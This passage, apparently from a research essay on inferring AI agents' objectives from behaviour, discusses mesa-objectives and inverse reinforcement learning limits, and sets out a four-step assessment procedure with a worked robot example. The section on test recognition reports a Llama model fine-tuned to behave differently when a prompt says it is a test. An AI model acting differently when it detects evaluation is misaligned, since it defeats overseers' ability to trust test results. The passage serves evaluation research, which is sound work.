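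The commenter later withdrew the proposal for a different reason, saying that the definitions were exactly backwards. An agent can act against its own internal objective, just as people who want to be happy often do things that make them unhappy. Behaviour across all environments therefore defines the behavioural objective. Sometimes only a constant reward will fit all of that behaviour, which might mean that the agent pursues nothing coherently, or that it coherently pursues different things in different sets of environments. A claim about a mesa-objective should then name the set of environments it covers.

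The correction seems right, and it agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even unlimited behavioural evidence reveals an agent's internal objective only if we assume something about how well the agent pursues it. It also fits the robot that wants parcels in the north building and misses in the south, because we can say what that robot wants only for each building separately.

### Agents that recognise a test

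Like the robot with a recording light on its camera, an agent that recognises a test violates the assumption of a fixed policy. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that the agent may be responding strategically or may have overfitted to the look of test questions, and that nobody can tell which from the test alone. To show that such agents are easy to make, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to comply when a prompt openly said it was a test. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied this.

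In IRL terms, situations without the signal are states the observer never visits, so the tests don't determine the reward there. Developers who know what the signal is can remove it and rerun the test. If they don't know, more tests of the same kind won't help, and they have to look for the signal in the network's internal activity or in records of real use.

### A procedure for the assessor

An assessor can make these problems visible, even when they have no solution, by working in four steps:

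1. State the behavioural model, including its parameters, the discount rate and what the agent is assumed to believe.
2. Vary each of these and see which conclusions survive.
3. Report the whole class of objectives that remain, with a few very different members as examples.
4. Choose a new environment where those members disagree, write down what each predicts, and run the agent there.

For the robot, the assessor might start with a Boltzmann model with β = 5, a discount rate of 0.9 and correct beliefs. The record shows a gap of 0.8 at the door. Changing β alters the size of the gap but not its direction. Changing the discount rate alters the inferred reward for a delivery, and if the planner can be indifferent, no reward is needed to explain the record. The report should therefore include at least a robot rewarded for deliveries, one rewarded for being in the corridor, and one that carries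 on out of habit. Allowing false beliefs adds a robot that is rewarded for deliveries but doesn't detect changes to the building.

The assessor then tells the robot about two changes, a jammed hatch and a door that always shuts before the robot can enter the corridor. The table gives the predicted share of visits on which it tries to carry on:

| Explanation | Training | Hatch jammed | Door always shuts |
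|---|---|---|---|
| Wants deliveries | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Wants to be in the corridor | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Carries on out of habit | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Wants deliveries, doesn't register the change | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A few dozen runs would distinguish the first two explanations from each other and from the rest. The last two predict the same behaviour in both tests, so the assessor would next use probes to check whether the robot's network represents the jam. If it doesn't, the robot's objective may still be to make deliveries, and the developers should make the jam noticeable and repeat the test. If the network clearly represents the jam and the robot carries on anyway, habit becomes the better explanation.
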